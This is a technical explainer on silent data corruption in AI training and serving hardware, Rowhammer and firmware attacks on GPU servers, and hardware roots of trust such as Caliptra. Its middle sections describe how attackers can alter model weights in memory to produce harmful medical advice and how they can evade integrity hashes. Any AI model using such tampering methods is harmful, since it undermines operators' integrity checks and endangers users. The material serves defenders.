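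The two ways of calculating a checksum add the same products in different orders, so their results differ slightly even on a perfect chip. The check therefore has to ignore differences below some tolerance, which means it also misses real errors that small. The classical tolerance is K × u, where K is the number of products that make up each entry and u is the format's relative rounding error. The theory behind it holds only if K × u is at most 0.01. For K = 4,096, Khosla gives a tolerance of about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic but 32 in bfloat16, so the formula is useless for bfloat16 at that size.

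Khosla measured the rounding noise instead. He collected about 80 million row checks from error-free bfloat16 multiplications on an NVIDIA T4 and set the tolerance to allow one false alarm per million multiplications. He then flipped bits in the results of finished multiplications. The check caught 304 of 400 single flips in exponent bits (76%), short of the 90% target he had set before collecting any data. It caught none of 600 samples with flips in the lowest fraction bits.

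Gao and colleagues calculate a tolerance from the average and spread of the numbers in each matrix. They caught every flip in the top five exponent bits without a false alarm. Khosla flipped all eight exponent bits, which may explain much of the difference.

Real defects can be harder to detect than either kind of flip. Khosla notes that checksums in 32-bit arithmetic flagged only one of the 15 defective Amazon servers that Ma and colleagues studied. The errors on the others were small enough to be mistaken for rounding errors.

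### Checking a training run as it happens

AEGIS, the system that Lei and colleagues built for ByteDance, makes the checksum more sensitive by calculating it before the GPU rounds its results to 16 bits. The matrix units in modern GPUs multiply 16-bit numbers but add up the products in 32 bits, and round only at the end. In tests with injected errors, the errors had to be about 10,000 times larger for checksums taken after the rounding to detect them at a similar rate. The disadvantage is that engineers have to modify the multiplication routine itself.

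AEGIS has a separate check for attention. In the backward pass, the gradient dV equals PᵀdO, where P holds the attention weights and dO is the incoming gradient. Each row of P sums to 1, so each column of dV must have the same total as the corresponding column of dO. An earlier error that stops a row of P from summing to 1 also makes these totals differ.

The most productive check uses computation that training already repeats. To save memory, many training programs discard intermediate results after the forward pass and recalculate them for the backward pass. AEGIS reduces both versions to short fingerprints and compares them. The two versions should match in every bit, so the check needs no tolerance for numerical differences.

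A suspicious checksum can be a false alarm, so AEGIS saves the affected row and its inputs, repeats the calculation while the GPU would otherwise be waiting for data, and reports corruption only if the results differ. To limit repeats, it raises its tolerance after an alarm and lowers it again after a quiet period.

In 35 million GPU-hours, AEGIS found 18 incidents involving 13 faulty GPUs, equivalent to one incident every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. Only three incidents caused a visible training failure. Thirteen of the incidents occurred in the first half of the deployment and five in the second, after engineers had removed many of the faulty GPUs. The fingerprint comparison found 12 incidents, and the checksums and a related statistical warning found the other six. AEGIS also identified all eight of the faulty machines tested earlier with the vendor's diagnostics, which had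 caught two. No single AEGIS check identified all eight.

Full checking slowed training by at most 2.6%. In production, ByteDance applied the checksums to only a sample of operations, which reduced the slowdown to 0.86%. The team later replayed jobs and investigated crashes, and found one faulty GPU that AEGIS had missed. The GPU's error was in a part of the model that AEGIS did not cover.

Sampling can be slow to find a defect. Google's known-defective AI accelerators had a median rate of about one wrong output per 1,100 hours of checking. If checks covered 1% of a chip's running time, the first detection at that rate would take about 12 years on average. Mitra and colleagues still favour sampling because it takes little compute, and because manufacturing defects are permanent, so the operator has many chances to catch them.

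Repeating a calculation on the same GPU also fails to reveal an error if the GPU makes the same mistake twice. Mitra and colleagues consider this a minor problem, because the chip's internal state differs between runs. Every fault that Lei and colleagues saw was intermittent, but AEGIS would have had the most trouble finding faults that were not intermittent.

A second chip avoids the problem but increases hardware costs. Meta describes a compromise in which "shadow" machines repeat randomly chosen training steps. For CPU programs, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built Orthrus, which caught 87% of injected errors with one core reserved for checking and 96% with four.

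Monitoring the loss, or the size of the weight updates as the TU Berlin detector does, takes much less compute. But when Zheng and colleagues injected faults into training runs, monitoring the loss detected only 16% of them, after an average of 127 steps.

### Tracing an anomaly to one GPU

With ordinary settings, engineers can't identify a hardware error by rerunning the same steps after a loss spike and comparing the results bit by bit, because healthy GPUs can also produce different results. Threads on a GPU may add their results in whatever order they finish, and software libraries may choose a different multiplication routine from one run to the next. If a network card fails, the remaining GPUs may combine their gradients along a different route, which also changes the order of addition.

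ByteDance removes these differences by fixing the random seeds, the choice of routines, the order of additions within each GPU, and the way GPUs combine their results. Training still shuffles its data, but a replay repeats the same shuffle. ByteDance uses these settings throughout production, so a replay runs under the same conditions as the original error. The settings changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%.

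ByteDance's diagnosis system, SDCHunter, depends on this repeatability. It starts when engineers notice an anomaly, and proceeds as follows.

1. SDCHunter reloads a checkpoint and divides the cluster into two replicas, which train on the same batch of data.
2. A large model runs as a series of stages on different GPUs. SDCHunter hashes the data at each stage boundary and compares the two replicas. If it cannot tell which one is wrong, it adds a third on spare machines.
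3. It removes the suspicious group of machines, and training resumes from the last verified checkpoint.
4. Away from the live job, SDCHunter replays the faulty step on the suspicious group and on a healthy reference group, this time hashing every intermediate tensor (an array of numbers). The first tensor that differs reveals which operation went wrong and on which GPU.
5. It replays the original workload on that GPU many times to confirm the fault.

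The search for the suspicious group replays fewer than 100 steps, and training can resume within an hour. Finding the individual GPU takes up to another hour. Zheng and colleagues put the overhead of the boundary hashes at 3%, and measured 1.1% to 3.9% depending on the model and cluster. Checking after every operation would make a run take almost eight times as long. Such heavy monitoring also lowered the error rate on two defective GPUs, perhaps because it changed their timing.

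SDCHunter had handled 40 production incidents when the paper was submitted. Zheng and colleagues credit it with finding 100% of the confirmed defective GPUs, but this figure is probably circular, because the percentages in their comparison fit a set of 40 GPUs, the same number SDCHunter itself had identified. Its result on injected faults, 91% after an average of three steps, is better evidence.

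The method needs a visible symptom, and 15 of the 18 incidents in AEGIS's deployment produced none. It also often misses rare faults. If each step counts as one replay, 100 steps would expose a one-in-10,000 fault only about 1% of the time, so the one-hour figures probably apply to faults that recur more often.

Meta looks for the faulty machine by rerunning short pieces of training on smaller and smaller clusters until it finds a small group that still produces NaN values. This method is harder to use for subtle errors, because changing the number of GPUs also changes the arithmetic. In ByteDance's tests, moving a job from 64 healthy GPUs to 128 altered the loss more than a defective GPU did. Meta also saves checkpoints at shorter and shorter intervals, which helps engineers identify the faulty machine sooner and keep the NaN values from spreading beyond it.

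Once engineers have found the faulty GPU, they must decide how much work to discard. The first wrong tensor can appear well before the loss looks abnormal, so the newest checkpoint may already be corrupted. Engineers should also be slow to return a suspect GPU to service. After Lei and colleagues rebooted a GPU with a known memory fault, it passed every offline test, but the fault returned a month later.

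### Similar symptoms on sound chips

Faulty software can look much like a faulty chip. In August and September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models received unusually poor answers, which Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes to three infrastructure bugs.

On 5 August, a routing error began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but after Anthropic changed how it distributed traffic, that rose to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages usually went to the same kind of server, so some users had repeated problems while others had none. A few defective GPUs could produce a similar pattern of complaints.

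The second bug was a misconfiguration of Anthropic's servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and some generated code contained obvious syntax errors.

The third came from a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. To choose the next token, Claude's software has to find the most probable candidates across several chips. Some of these operations ran in 16-bit precision and others in 32-bit, so they could give different results for which token was most probable, and the software could drop that token altogether. Engineers had worked around this in December 2024. When they replaced the workaround in August 2025, they exposed a deeper bug that sometimes made a fast, approximate routine for finding the top candidates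 return completely wrong results.

The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could fail once and work the next time. The fault was in the software, and the same code gave correct results on CPUs, but an engineer who knew only about the intermittent failures might reasonably have suspected a marginal chip.

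Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company switched to an exact routine for choosing tokens, which is slightly less efficient, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

Comparing chips helps to separate hardware defects from software bugs, because a defect stays with one chip, while a compiler bug can affect every chip that runs the same code under the same conditions. Two healthy replicas with the same bug would produce identical wrong hashes, so SDCHunter would find no mismatch. But a mismatch does not prove that the hardware is at fault. AEGIS once raised an alarm because a bug in the training software had overwritten the wrong part of memory.

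To catch a bug that all replicas share, engineers need to compare their results with those of a different implementation, such as the same calculation on a CPU. Different implementations usually add numbers in different orders, so their results will not match bit for bit even when both are correct. Engineers must therefore choose how large a difference to tolerate.

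## How attackers alter a running model through memory and firmware

An attacker can deliberately change the same numbers in a model that defects and software bugs corrupt by accident, and may choose changes that leave most of the model's answers intact.

Checking the weights file doesn't prevent this. Suppose the hospital's provider hashes the file on disk, gets the approved value and copies the weights into GPU memory, where they may stay for weeks. The hash covers only the file, so it won't reveal a later change to the copy the GPU uses. Eclypsium, the firmware-security company that International Business Times quotes on the "integrity gap", says an attacker could also change adapters (small sets of extra weights that specialise a model) and system prompts (the operator's standing instructions) after verification.

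An attacker can reach them by four main routes.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Guarantee that fails | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another program on the same GPU | Permission to run ordinary GPU code | Separation between programs' memory | A few bits at first, and in the worst case anything on the server |
| The host system | Administrator rights | Separation between the host and its customers' work | Weights, prompts and the program that runs the model |
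| The management controller | A login or a flaw in its firmware | Protection of the host's firmware and start-up settings | What the server starts, and so everything that runs on it |
| A device with direct memory access | Control of a network card or similar device | Limits on which memory the device can reach | Memory contents, without help from the operating system |

According to *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026), the host is the easiest target. It has an operating system and drivers to attack, and an intruder who controls them needs no special hardware technique. The first route is the most surprising because the attacker starts with no special rights.

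### Rowhammer

GPU memory is a form of DRAM, which stores each bit as electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the hardware has to refresh every cell regularly. In GDDR6, a type common on workstation graphics cards, it does so every 32 milliseconds. The cells are arranged in rows, and the chip activates a whole row to read any part of it. Each activation slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows. If a program activates one row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell in the next row can lose enough charge to flip its bit. Researchers call this Rowhammer and have known about it in CPU memory for more than a decade.

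The system normally protects one program's data by blocking other programs from writing to it. Rowhammer gets around this because the attacker accesses only their own memory, which the system allows, and the damage occurs in neighbouring rows. Memory makers have added a defence that looks for heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. But it can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers have repeatedly found ways to overwhelm it.

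The University of Toronto's *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card. It targeted the RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. Osborne's *AI's hidden attack surface* (2026) reports that the attack cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping one bit. Guessing would score about the same on a test with 1,000 possible answers.

The attack had two practical limits. The team found about 16 vulnerable bits per gigabyte, or one in roughly 540 million. A flip does the most damage in the top exponent bit, which is only one of the 16 bits in each weight, so a gigabyte of weights would have about one such bit in a vulnerable cell. The attack also worked only with error-correcting (ECC) memory off. NVIDIA said in a July 2025 notice that enabling ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem", as quoted by The Hacker News in *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC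 on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026).

GPUBreach (2026), from the same university, changed the GPU's page tables instead of a model's weights. Page tables record where each program's data is in physical memory, so a flipped bit in one can give a program access to someone else's memory. The researchers used this to take control of the whole server from an ordinary GPU program. An attacker with that control can rewrite a model's weights directly, regardless of where the weak cells are.

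GPUBreach worked even with the server's IOMMU switched on. The IOMMU is the hardware that limits which parts of the CPU's memory a device can access. Two other attacks published in 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, also took control of the server, but with the IOMMU off. ECC still stopped all of these attacks.

### How GPUThor overcame error correction

In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a way to disturb the target rows much more intensely without triggering the memory's own defence. They reported the attack to NVIDIA in April 2026 and published in August. The table compares results on the same card, the RTX A6000.

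| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte, ECC off | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined a model's accuracy, ECC off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the server, ECC off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the server, ECC on |

Lin and colleagues also report a 23,500-fold increase over GPUHammer, but that figure compares the A6000 with the more vulnerable RTX A5000. On the A6000 alone, the increase was about 7,000-fold.

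The number of flips matters because ECC on these cards protects memory in chunks of 16 bytes. It can repair one flipped bit in a chunk and detect two. If F flips fall at random among M chunks, the expected number of pairs that share a chunk is

F(F − 1) / 2M

The A6000's memory is divided into banks, each with about 8.4 million chunks. GPUHammer's two flips per bank would therefore land in the same chunk about once in 8.4 million tries. GPUThor averaged 14,311 flips per bank, for which the formula gives about 12 pairs of flips in the same chunk. It found 5 to 26 such pairs in each of the four banks tested, with an average of 13.

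With ECC enabled, the A6000 produced 94 errors that ECC could detect but not correct, or about one an hour. Each one stops every program on the card until someone resets the card. If a reset takes 18 minutes, an attacker could keep the card out of service for about five and a half hours a day. Nine of these errors in one bank also make the GPU report itself as defective, so an operator could mistake the attack for worn-out memory and send back a working card.

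The team also found one case of three flipped bits in the same chunk. ECC processed them as a single error, flipped a fourth bit and recorded a successful repair. The program continued with the wrong data, so the attack caused silent data corruption.

Lin and colleagues used this error to take control of the server with both ECC and the IOMMU on. Two-bit errors were also enough when the IOMMU was off, because the GPU keeps running for about ten milliseconds after detecting them. Finding suitable weak cells took four days on the A6000, and the attack then took less than two minutes. With ECC off, the whole process took about a minute on each of the four cards the team attacked.

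The researchers got the ECC result on one card, which they owned and nobody else was using. An attacker in a cloud would need several days on the same GPU, since weak cells differ between cards. But the provider that rented the team its other three vulnerable cards had left ECC off and gave customers no way to turn it on.

### Whether data-centre GPUs are vulnerable

The four vulnerable cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, all use GDDR6 memory and belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which dates from 2020. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips when they tried GPUThor on the A10, L4 and L40 data-centre cards, the RTX 4090, a mobile RTX 3080, and newer workstation cards from the Ada generation. They also found none on the A30, a data-centre card with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type inside the packages of the GPUs that run most large models.

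These negative results don't show that the cards are immune, because the team tested one gigabyte of memory on each card and used access patterns it had worked out for other chips. The memory might have a better defence that a different pattern could still defeat, or it might not be vulnerable at all. GPUThor also didn't test the A100, the H100 or any later data-centre GPU with HBM.

From the A100 onwards, NVIDIA's server GPUs can confine an unrepairable error to the program that encountered it, which makes it harder to put the whole card out of service. HBM3 also has extra error correction inside the memory chips. But three flips in one chunk could still get past the GPU's main ECC, and researchers have used Rowhammer against DDR5, a CPU memory that also has error correction inside the chip. Rowhammer may therefore be possible on H100s, but nobody has demonstrated it. For a hospital whose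 model runs on them, flaws in the server's management system are probably more urgent.

### Weaknesses in the management controller

The baseboard management controller can change a server's start-up settings and install firmware, so an intruder who takes it over has most of what they need to control the host. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's security researchers attacked controller firmware from American Megatrends (AMI) that many server makers use. Without access to the source code, they found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits.

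Some of the attacks needed a login to the controller, but the team could also obtain its usernames and passwords. Another flaw let them run their own code on the controller without logging in. The firmware lacked several standard protections that modern computers have against this type of attack.

From the controller, the team reached the host's operating system without a password for it. They also showed they could disable Secure Boot, which lets only signed software start, by changing the host's stored settings. They did not try to alter a model, but an intruder with the same access could replace the program that loads one. Reinstalling the host's operating system might not remove the intruder, because the controller runs separately.

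AMI has issued fixes, but operators still have to install them. NVIDIA also advises operators to put controllers on a separate network and never expose them to the internet, but runZero found some that were exposed.

### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

In October 2026, Eclypsium, working with NVIDIA, showed how an attacker could alter a model's answers after gaining access to the server's management controller or its data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor. Certain protective settings also had to be off, according to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish summary of the findings. From the DPU, the attacker could read and change code and data in the server's memory.

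The researchers changed a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. Another altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium says that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users would notice nothing, according to the Taiwanese news article *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026). Such targeted changes are more worrying for the hospital than GPUHammer's result, because staff would quickly stop using a model that was wrong 99.9% of the time but might trust one that gave bad advice only about chest pain.

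Ordinary security tools did not reveal the change. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, Eclypsium's announcement (Garland, 2026), describes the effect as "outside the visibility of traditional security controls". This is plausible, because such tools mostly run on the host and look for suspicious files, programs and network traffic. A DPU can write to memory without changing any file or starting a program on the host, so the weights file on disk would still pass its hash check.

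NVIDIA responded that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory-access protection blocks this route. Eclypsium says that the protection depends on how operators configure and use it, and that the problem is not specific to NVIDIA's hardware. These positions are compatible, since the demonstration relied on protective settings being off. The number of AI servers with these settings off matters more than the demonstration itself, but there is no public count. Lin and colleagues note that the IOMMU, a common protection of this type, is often off by default on Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux.

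Both companies also have a commercial interest. Eclypsium sells a platform for checking the hardware and firmware of AI servers, and NVIDIA announced a new security platform at about the same time. Two independent hardware-security experts reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible. Still, the demonstration is better evidence of what an intruder could do after gaining access than of how easy it would be to gain access.

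### Defences and their limits

Lin and colleagues recommend giving each customer a whole GPU, which stops one customer from disturbing another's memory. Customers who need only part of a GPU then have to pay for all of it. This also doesn't stop an attack from an untrusted program that a customer runs on its own GPU. The team used such a program to take control of the server with ECC on, so operators also need to restrict who can run GPU code.

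ECC is still worth using. On GDDR6 cards it repairs nearly all the flips that Rowhammer causes, though it takes up 6.25% of the memory and slows programs by up to 10%. A sudden rise in its count of repaired errors can also reveal an attack, but the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and it recorded the dangerous three-bit error as a successful repair. Stronger codes would use more memory and bandwidth. Better defences inside the memory chips would address the cause, but operators can't add them to cards they already own.

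The main defence against a malicious device is an IOMMU with strict settings. An intruder who controls the host can loosen those settings, so the IOMMU works best alongside checks on the host's software.

Firmware verification compares each device's firmware with a version signed by its maker, and can detect code planted by an intruder. It would not have detected the flaws that NVIDIA found, because they were in AMI's genuine firmware. Verification at start-up, including measured boot, also cannot detect later changes to memory.

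To detect such a change, the operator can hash the weights again while they are in memory. A GPU that reads three terabytes per second can read 75 gigabytes of weights in about 25 milliseconds, although calculating the hash takes longer. It is harder to know what the hash should be. The program that loads a model may split its weights between GPUs, rearrange them or convert them to a smaller number format, so the hash of the copy in memory will not match that of the file. The operator needs a separate reference hash for each arrangement and number format, calculated from unaltered weights.

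An intruder can also avoid detection by restoring the original weights before the check runs. If checks occur at random times, ten minutes apart on average, a change that lasts one minute has only about a 10% chance of being caught. If the host's software calculates the hash, an intruder who controls the host can make it report the approved value. Running the check inside a TEE makes this harder, though researchers have broken TEE protections too.

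Even a reliable check of the weights would miss a change to the system prompt or to the program that runs the model. The operator can hash those too, since they should stay the same between requests. But the model's intermediate results are different for every request, so there is no approved hash to compare them with.

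## Hardware roots of trust and the manufacturers behind them

An intruder who controls the host can falsify a hash check of the weights. Moving the check down a layer doesn't solve the problem, because an intruder in the layer below can feed false information to whichever layer does the checking. The operating system depends on the boot loader, the small program that loads it, and the boot loader depends on the firmware that loads it.

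The chain therefore has to start with something that no other software loaded and that nobody can rewrite. In most chips this is a short program that the manufacturer builds into the circuits as read-only memory (ROM) and that runs as soon as the power comes on. This program is a root of trust, the component that everyone has to assume behaves correctly before they can derive trust in the others.

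### Secure boot and measured boot

In secure boot, each start-up stage checks the signature on the next stage and runs that stage only if the check passes. In measured boot, each stage records a hash of the next stage, then runs it whatever the hash is.

Suppose the hospital's provider is still using two-year-old firmware with a known vulnerability. The maker's signature on it is valid, so secure boot lets it run unless the chip also checks the version. Measured boot also lets it run but records the version, so the hospital can refuse to send its data. Measured boot offers no protection if nobody checks that record, which is why many servers use both secure boot and measured boot.

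Later software must not be able to edit the record. Chips ensure this with a special register that software can read but cannot set to a value of its choice. Software can only "extend" it:

new register = H(old register ‖ measurement)

Here H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. The register starts at zero, and only a restart clears it. In a start-up with three stages, where m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the hashes of the firmware, boot loader and operating system, the register takes these values:

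- R₁ = H(0 ‖ m₁)
- R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ m₂)
- R₃ = H(R₂ ‖ m₃)

In a simplified example, the three measurements are 12, 45 and 78, and a toy rule replaces the hash: multiply the old value by 10, add the measurement, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97.

| Start-up | Measurements in order | Register after each stage |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12, 45, 78 | 12, 68, **79** |
| Altered boot loader | 12, 46, 78 | 12, 69, **89** |
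| Last two stages swapped | 12, 78, 45 | 12, 4, **85** |

The altered boot loader could start a malicious operating system and record 78, the measurement of the genuine one. But the firmware recorded the altered boot loader's measurement, 46, before running it, and the boot loader cannot remove that entry. The record is therefore reliable up to and including the first bad stage, but later entries may be false.

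The toy rule is easy to cheat. If the altered boot loader records 68 instead of 78 as its last measurement, the register returns to 79. With a real hash function such as SHA-384, nobody knows a practical way to find such a value.

A final register value doesn't reveal which programs ran, so the machine also keeps a log of the measurements. Anyone with the log can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the register. The log needs no protection of its own, because an edited log would give a different result.

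### Keys that depend on the firmware

A register is useful to the hospital only if the chip can sign its contents. If the chip gave the same signing key to all firmware, malicious firmware could use the key to sign a false record. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, avoids this by making the key depend on the firmware.

Each chip contains a random number that no other chip has, the unique device secret. At start-up, the chip combines this secret with the hash of the first firmware:

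CDI = HMAC(device secret, H(first firmware))

HMAC hashes a message together with a secret, and the result here is called the compound device identifier (CDI). The chip derives a pair of signing keys from the CDI and blocks access to the device secret until the next start-up. The keys are the same every time unless the firmware changes, when even a one-bit difference produces completely different keys. The new firmware cannot compute the device secret or the old keys from its CDI.

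Each layer can derive the next layer's CDI by combining its own CDI with the next layer's hash, and it passes on only the result. It also signs a certificate containing the next layer's key and measurement. The manufacturer signs the first certificate in the chain.

This arrangement limits the damage from a leaked key. If a flaw in version 1 of the firmware exposes its key, a thief can sign messages with it. But the key's certificate identifies the firmware as version 1, so a careful checker will reject those messages. After an update to version 2, the chip derives a new key that the thief cannot calculate.

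### Caliptra, an open root of trust

AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra in 2022. Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud, and a colleague described it as a reusable block that manufacturers can build into CPUs, GPUs and other chips. The specification, *Caliptra*, comes from CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, and has reached version 2.1. Caliptra has its own small processor, ROM and key store, and should take up less than one square millimetre of a large chip.

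It follows DICE, with some additions, and produces a chain of keys.

| Key | What it depends on | Who or what signs its certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Initial device identity | The device secret | The manufacturer |
| Local device identity | The above, plus random data that the owner can add | The initial identity key |
| First firmware key | The above, plus the first firmware's hash and the chip's security settings | The local identity key |
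| Runtime firmware key | The above, plus the hash of the firmware that stays running | The first firmware key |

Caliptra applies secure boot to its own firmware. The ROM first checks that the public keys supplied with the firmware match a hash of the manufacturer's keys. This hash is stored in fuses, which are links that the factory can burn but nobody can restore. The ROM also checks that none of the keys in use has been revoked. It then verifies one signature from the manufacturer and one from the machine's owner, and compares both pieces of firmware with the hashes in the signed file. Finally, it checks that the version is not too old. If any step fails, the firmware does not run.

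Chips also have debug ports that let engineers read a chip's internal state. If someone unlocks Caliptra's port, the hardware clears the keys and replaces the device secret with a well-known debug value, so the chip can no longer sign as a production device.

For measured boot, Caliptra has 32 registers of 384 bits each. It records its own firmware in pairs of these registers, one for what is running now and one for everything that has run since power-on. Data centres need both because they often update firmware without restarting the machine. Suppose version B has a serious flaw, and one machine has moved from version A to B to C while another has moved directly from A to C. Both now run C, but on the first machine B may have tampered with data that C still uses. The cumulative register differs between the two machines, and B could not have erased its own entry.

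Caliptra provides less assurance about the rest of the chip. In "passive" mode, the chip's other start-up code measures its own firmware and sends Caliptra the result. Caliptra can store at most eight such measurements before its own firmware is running. A chip that needs more must keep attestation off until the next full restart. The specification lists false measurements from the rest of the chip as a threat but gives no countermeasure. "Subsystem" mode, new in version 2, is stronger because Caliptra checks the other firmware itself before letting it run.

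### Separate chips and proprietary designs

Many servers already have another kind of root of trust, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A discrete TPM is a separate chip on the mainboard. Its registers follow the same extend rule, and it can keep a secret, such as a disk-encryption key, locked until the registers hold the expected values.

The CPU sends its measurements to the TPM over wires on the board. Russinovich notes that someone with physical access can attack this connection to falsify measurements or steal secrets. In Project Kirkland, Microsoft, Google, Infineon and Intel developed firmware changes that authenticate and encrypt the traffic. CHIPS Alliance considers a root of trust inside the main chip much harder to attack in this way, because an attacker can't simply clip a device onto the connection.

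A separate chip still has advantages. The server's builder can buy it from a company other than the CPU's manufacturer and replace it without replacing the CPU. Caliptra does not lock away secrets itself, but a separate TPM can hold a secret and release it only when Caliptra proves that the right firmware is running.

Before Caliptra, chip companies mostly built their own roots of trust, and many still do. A server with a CPU, GPUs and network cards from different companies may therefore contain several unrelated designs. A proprietary design can be as secure as an open one, and its secrecy may slow down attackers. But secrecy also slows down anyone who might find and report flaws, and customers have to rely on auditors the manufacturer chooses.

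### Failures in the root itself

The ROM is trustworthy partly because nobody can change it, but this also means nobody can fix its bugs. In 2019, a researcher published checkm8, an exploit for a bug in the ROM of many iPhones. Apple could fix the bug only in later chips. Finding bugs before production is therefore especially valuable. Microsoft hired the security company NCC Group to examine version 0.9 of Caliptra, including its ROM. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) reports 26 vulnerabilities across the ROM and the two pieces of firmware, all of which the Caliptra team addressed before publication.

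An attacker can make even correct code fail by briefly disturbing a chip's voltage or clock. This disturbance, called a glitch, can make the processor skip an instruction, such as the one that rejects a bad signature. Caliptra's specification calls for important checks to run more than once and for sensors that detect abnormal conditions. It also warns that an attacker who gets hold of a chip before delivery has almost unlimited time to attack it.

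Signing keys are another weak point. In 2023, intruders leaked private keys stolen from the computer maker MSI, including some for Boot Guard, Intel's form of secure boot. Caliptra lets a manufacturer burn a fuse to revoke a stolen key and switch to the next one. Requiring the owner's signature gives further protection. If the owner has fixed its own key in the fuses, a thief with only the manufacturer's key cannot produce firmware that the machine will accept. Otherwise the thief can sign with a new "owner" key, although that key's hash would appear in the chip's certificate.

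A thief could also copy the device secret before the chip reaches its owner and later impersonate the chip. Caliptra encrypts the secret in the fuses, but the decryption key is part of the circuit design, so a whole class of chips shares it. CHIPS Alliance expects attackers to extract such keys eventually and advises treating them as having little value.

A better defence is for the owner to have a new chip burn fresh random data into its fuses when it arrives, which changes the chip's local identity key. The owner then records the new key and accepts no other from that chip. A thief who copied the device secret earlier cannot calculate the new key, but might be able to interfere with its registration. A chip also has only two slots for random data, so a second-hand buyer may find both used. CHIPS Alliance (2026) announced a conference talk on a way to refresh a chip's identity without a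 large amount of fuse storage.

Attackers can also reinstall old firmware that has a known flaw, because its signature is still valid. To prevent this, each version of Caliptra's firmware has a security number, and the ROM rejects any version whose number is lower than the one in the fuses. The number in the fuses cannot be lowered, so once it is raised, the owner cannot return to firmware with a lower number if the new version causes trouble. The fuse counter also has a limited range, with a required minimum of 64, so CHIPS Alliance expects manufacturers to raise it sparingly. Manufacturers can also turn the counter off and prevent rollback by other means.

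Quantum computers are a more distant threat. Many chips sign with elliptic-curve keys, and a large enough quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public one. An attacker could then forge firmware signatures and device certificates. Most software could be updated to use new algorithms, but the code in a chip's ROM can't be changed, and a server chip may be in use for many years.

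Caliptra 2.1 requires two kinds of signature on its firmware, so an attacker would have to break both. One uses elliptic curves, and the other uses either LMS, which relies only on hash functions, or ML-DSA, a newer standard designed to resist quantum computers. The chip's certificates also have two signatures, the second of which uses ML-DSA. According to CHIPS Alliance's overview, *Caliptra*, the first version supported LMS for firmware, but ML-DSA arrived only in version 2.0. Chips based on the first version therefore have weaker long-term protection for their identities than for their firmware.

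### Hidden circuits

All these defences assume that the factory built the circuits as designed. Suppose someone added a few gates to the root of trust so that it reported the approved measurement whatever code was running. The device secret, certificates and signatures would all still be genuine, and the chip's checks on itself could not be relied on to reveal the change.

A malicious change to a chip's circuits is called a hardware Trojan. Most companies that design advanced chips send their designs to another company's factory, so someone at the factory or someone who intercepts the files could alter the design. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) proposes a way to rate the severity of such threats when attackers cooperate.

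One way to look for a Trojan is to photograph the chip and compare the images with its design. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, tested this on four real chips, each from a different generation of manufacturing technology. Generations are labelled in nanometres (nm), and smaller numbers mean newer generations with finer structures.

Because the researchers could not add Trojans to finished chips, one member of the team altered the design files so that each chip appeared to differ from its design in ten places, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. The others had to find the differences without knowing what or where they were.

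A chip's logic consists of standard cells, small ready-made circuits such as a NAND gate. Four changes on each chip imitated adding a cell where there should have been none, and six imitated replacing one cell with another. The team ground away the back of each chip, etched off the remaining silicon and photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope. Software then compared every cell with the design.

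| Generation | Cells examined | Extra cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. They also got 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, many caused by dust or debris, which is few enough for a person to check them all. But the three misses were all on the newest chip, which raised the question of whether better microscopes would solve the problem.

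In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) answered it with the same images. They compared cells by the positions of their vias, the vertical connections that appear as bright dots. To reduce the effect of dust and noise, they combined 50 examples of each type of cell. Their method found all six replaced cells on the 28 nm chip and cut false alarms for replaced cells from 343 to 91. On the 65 nm chip, however, it produced more than 5,000 false alarms because it misidentified bright spots in the images as vias.

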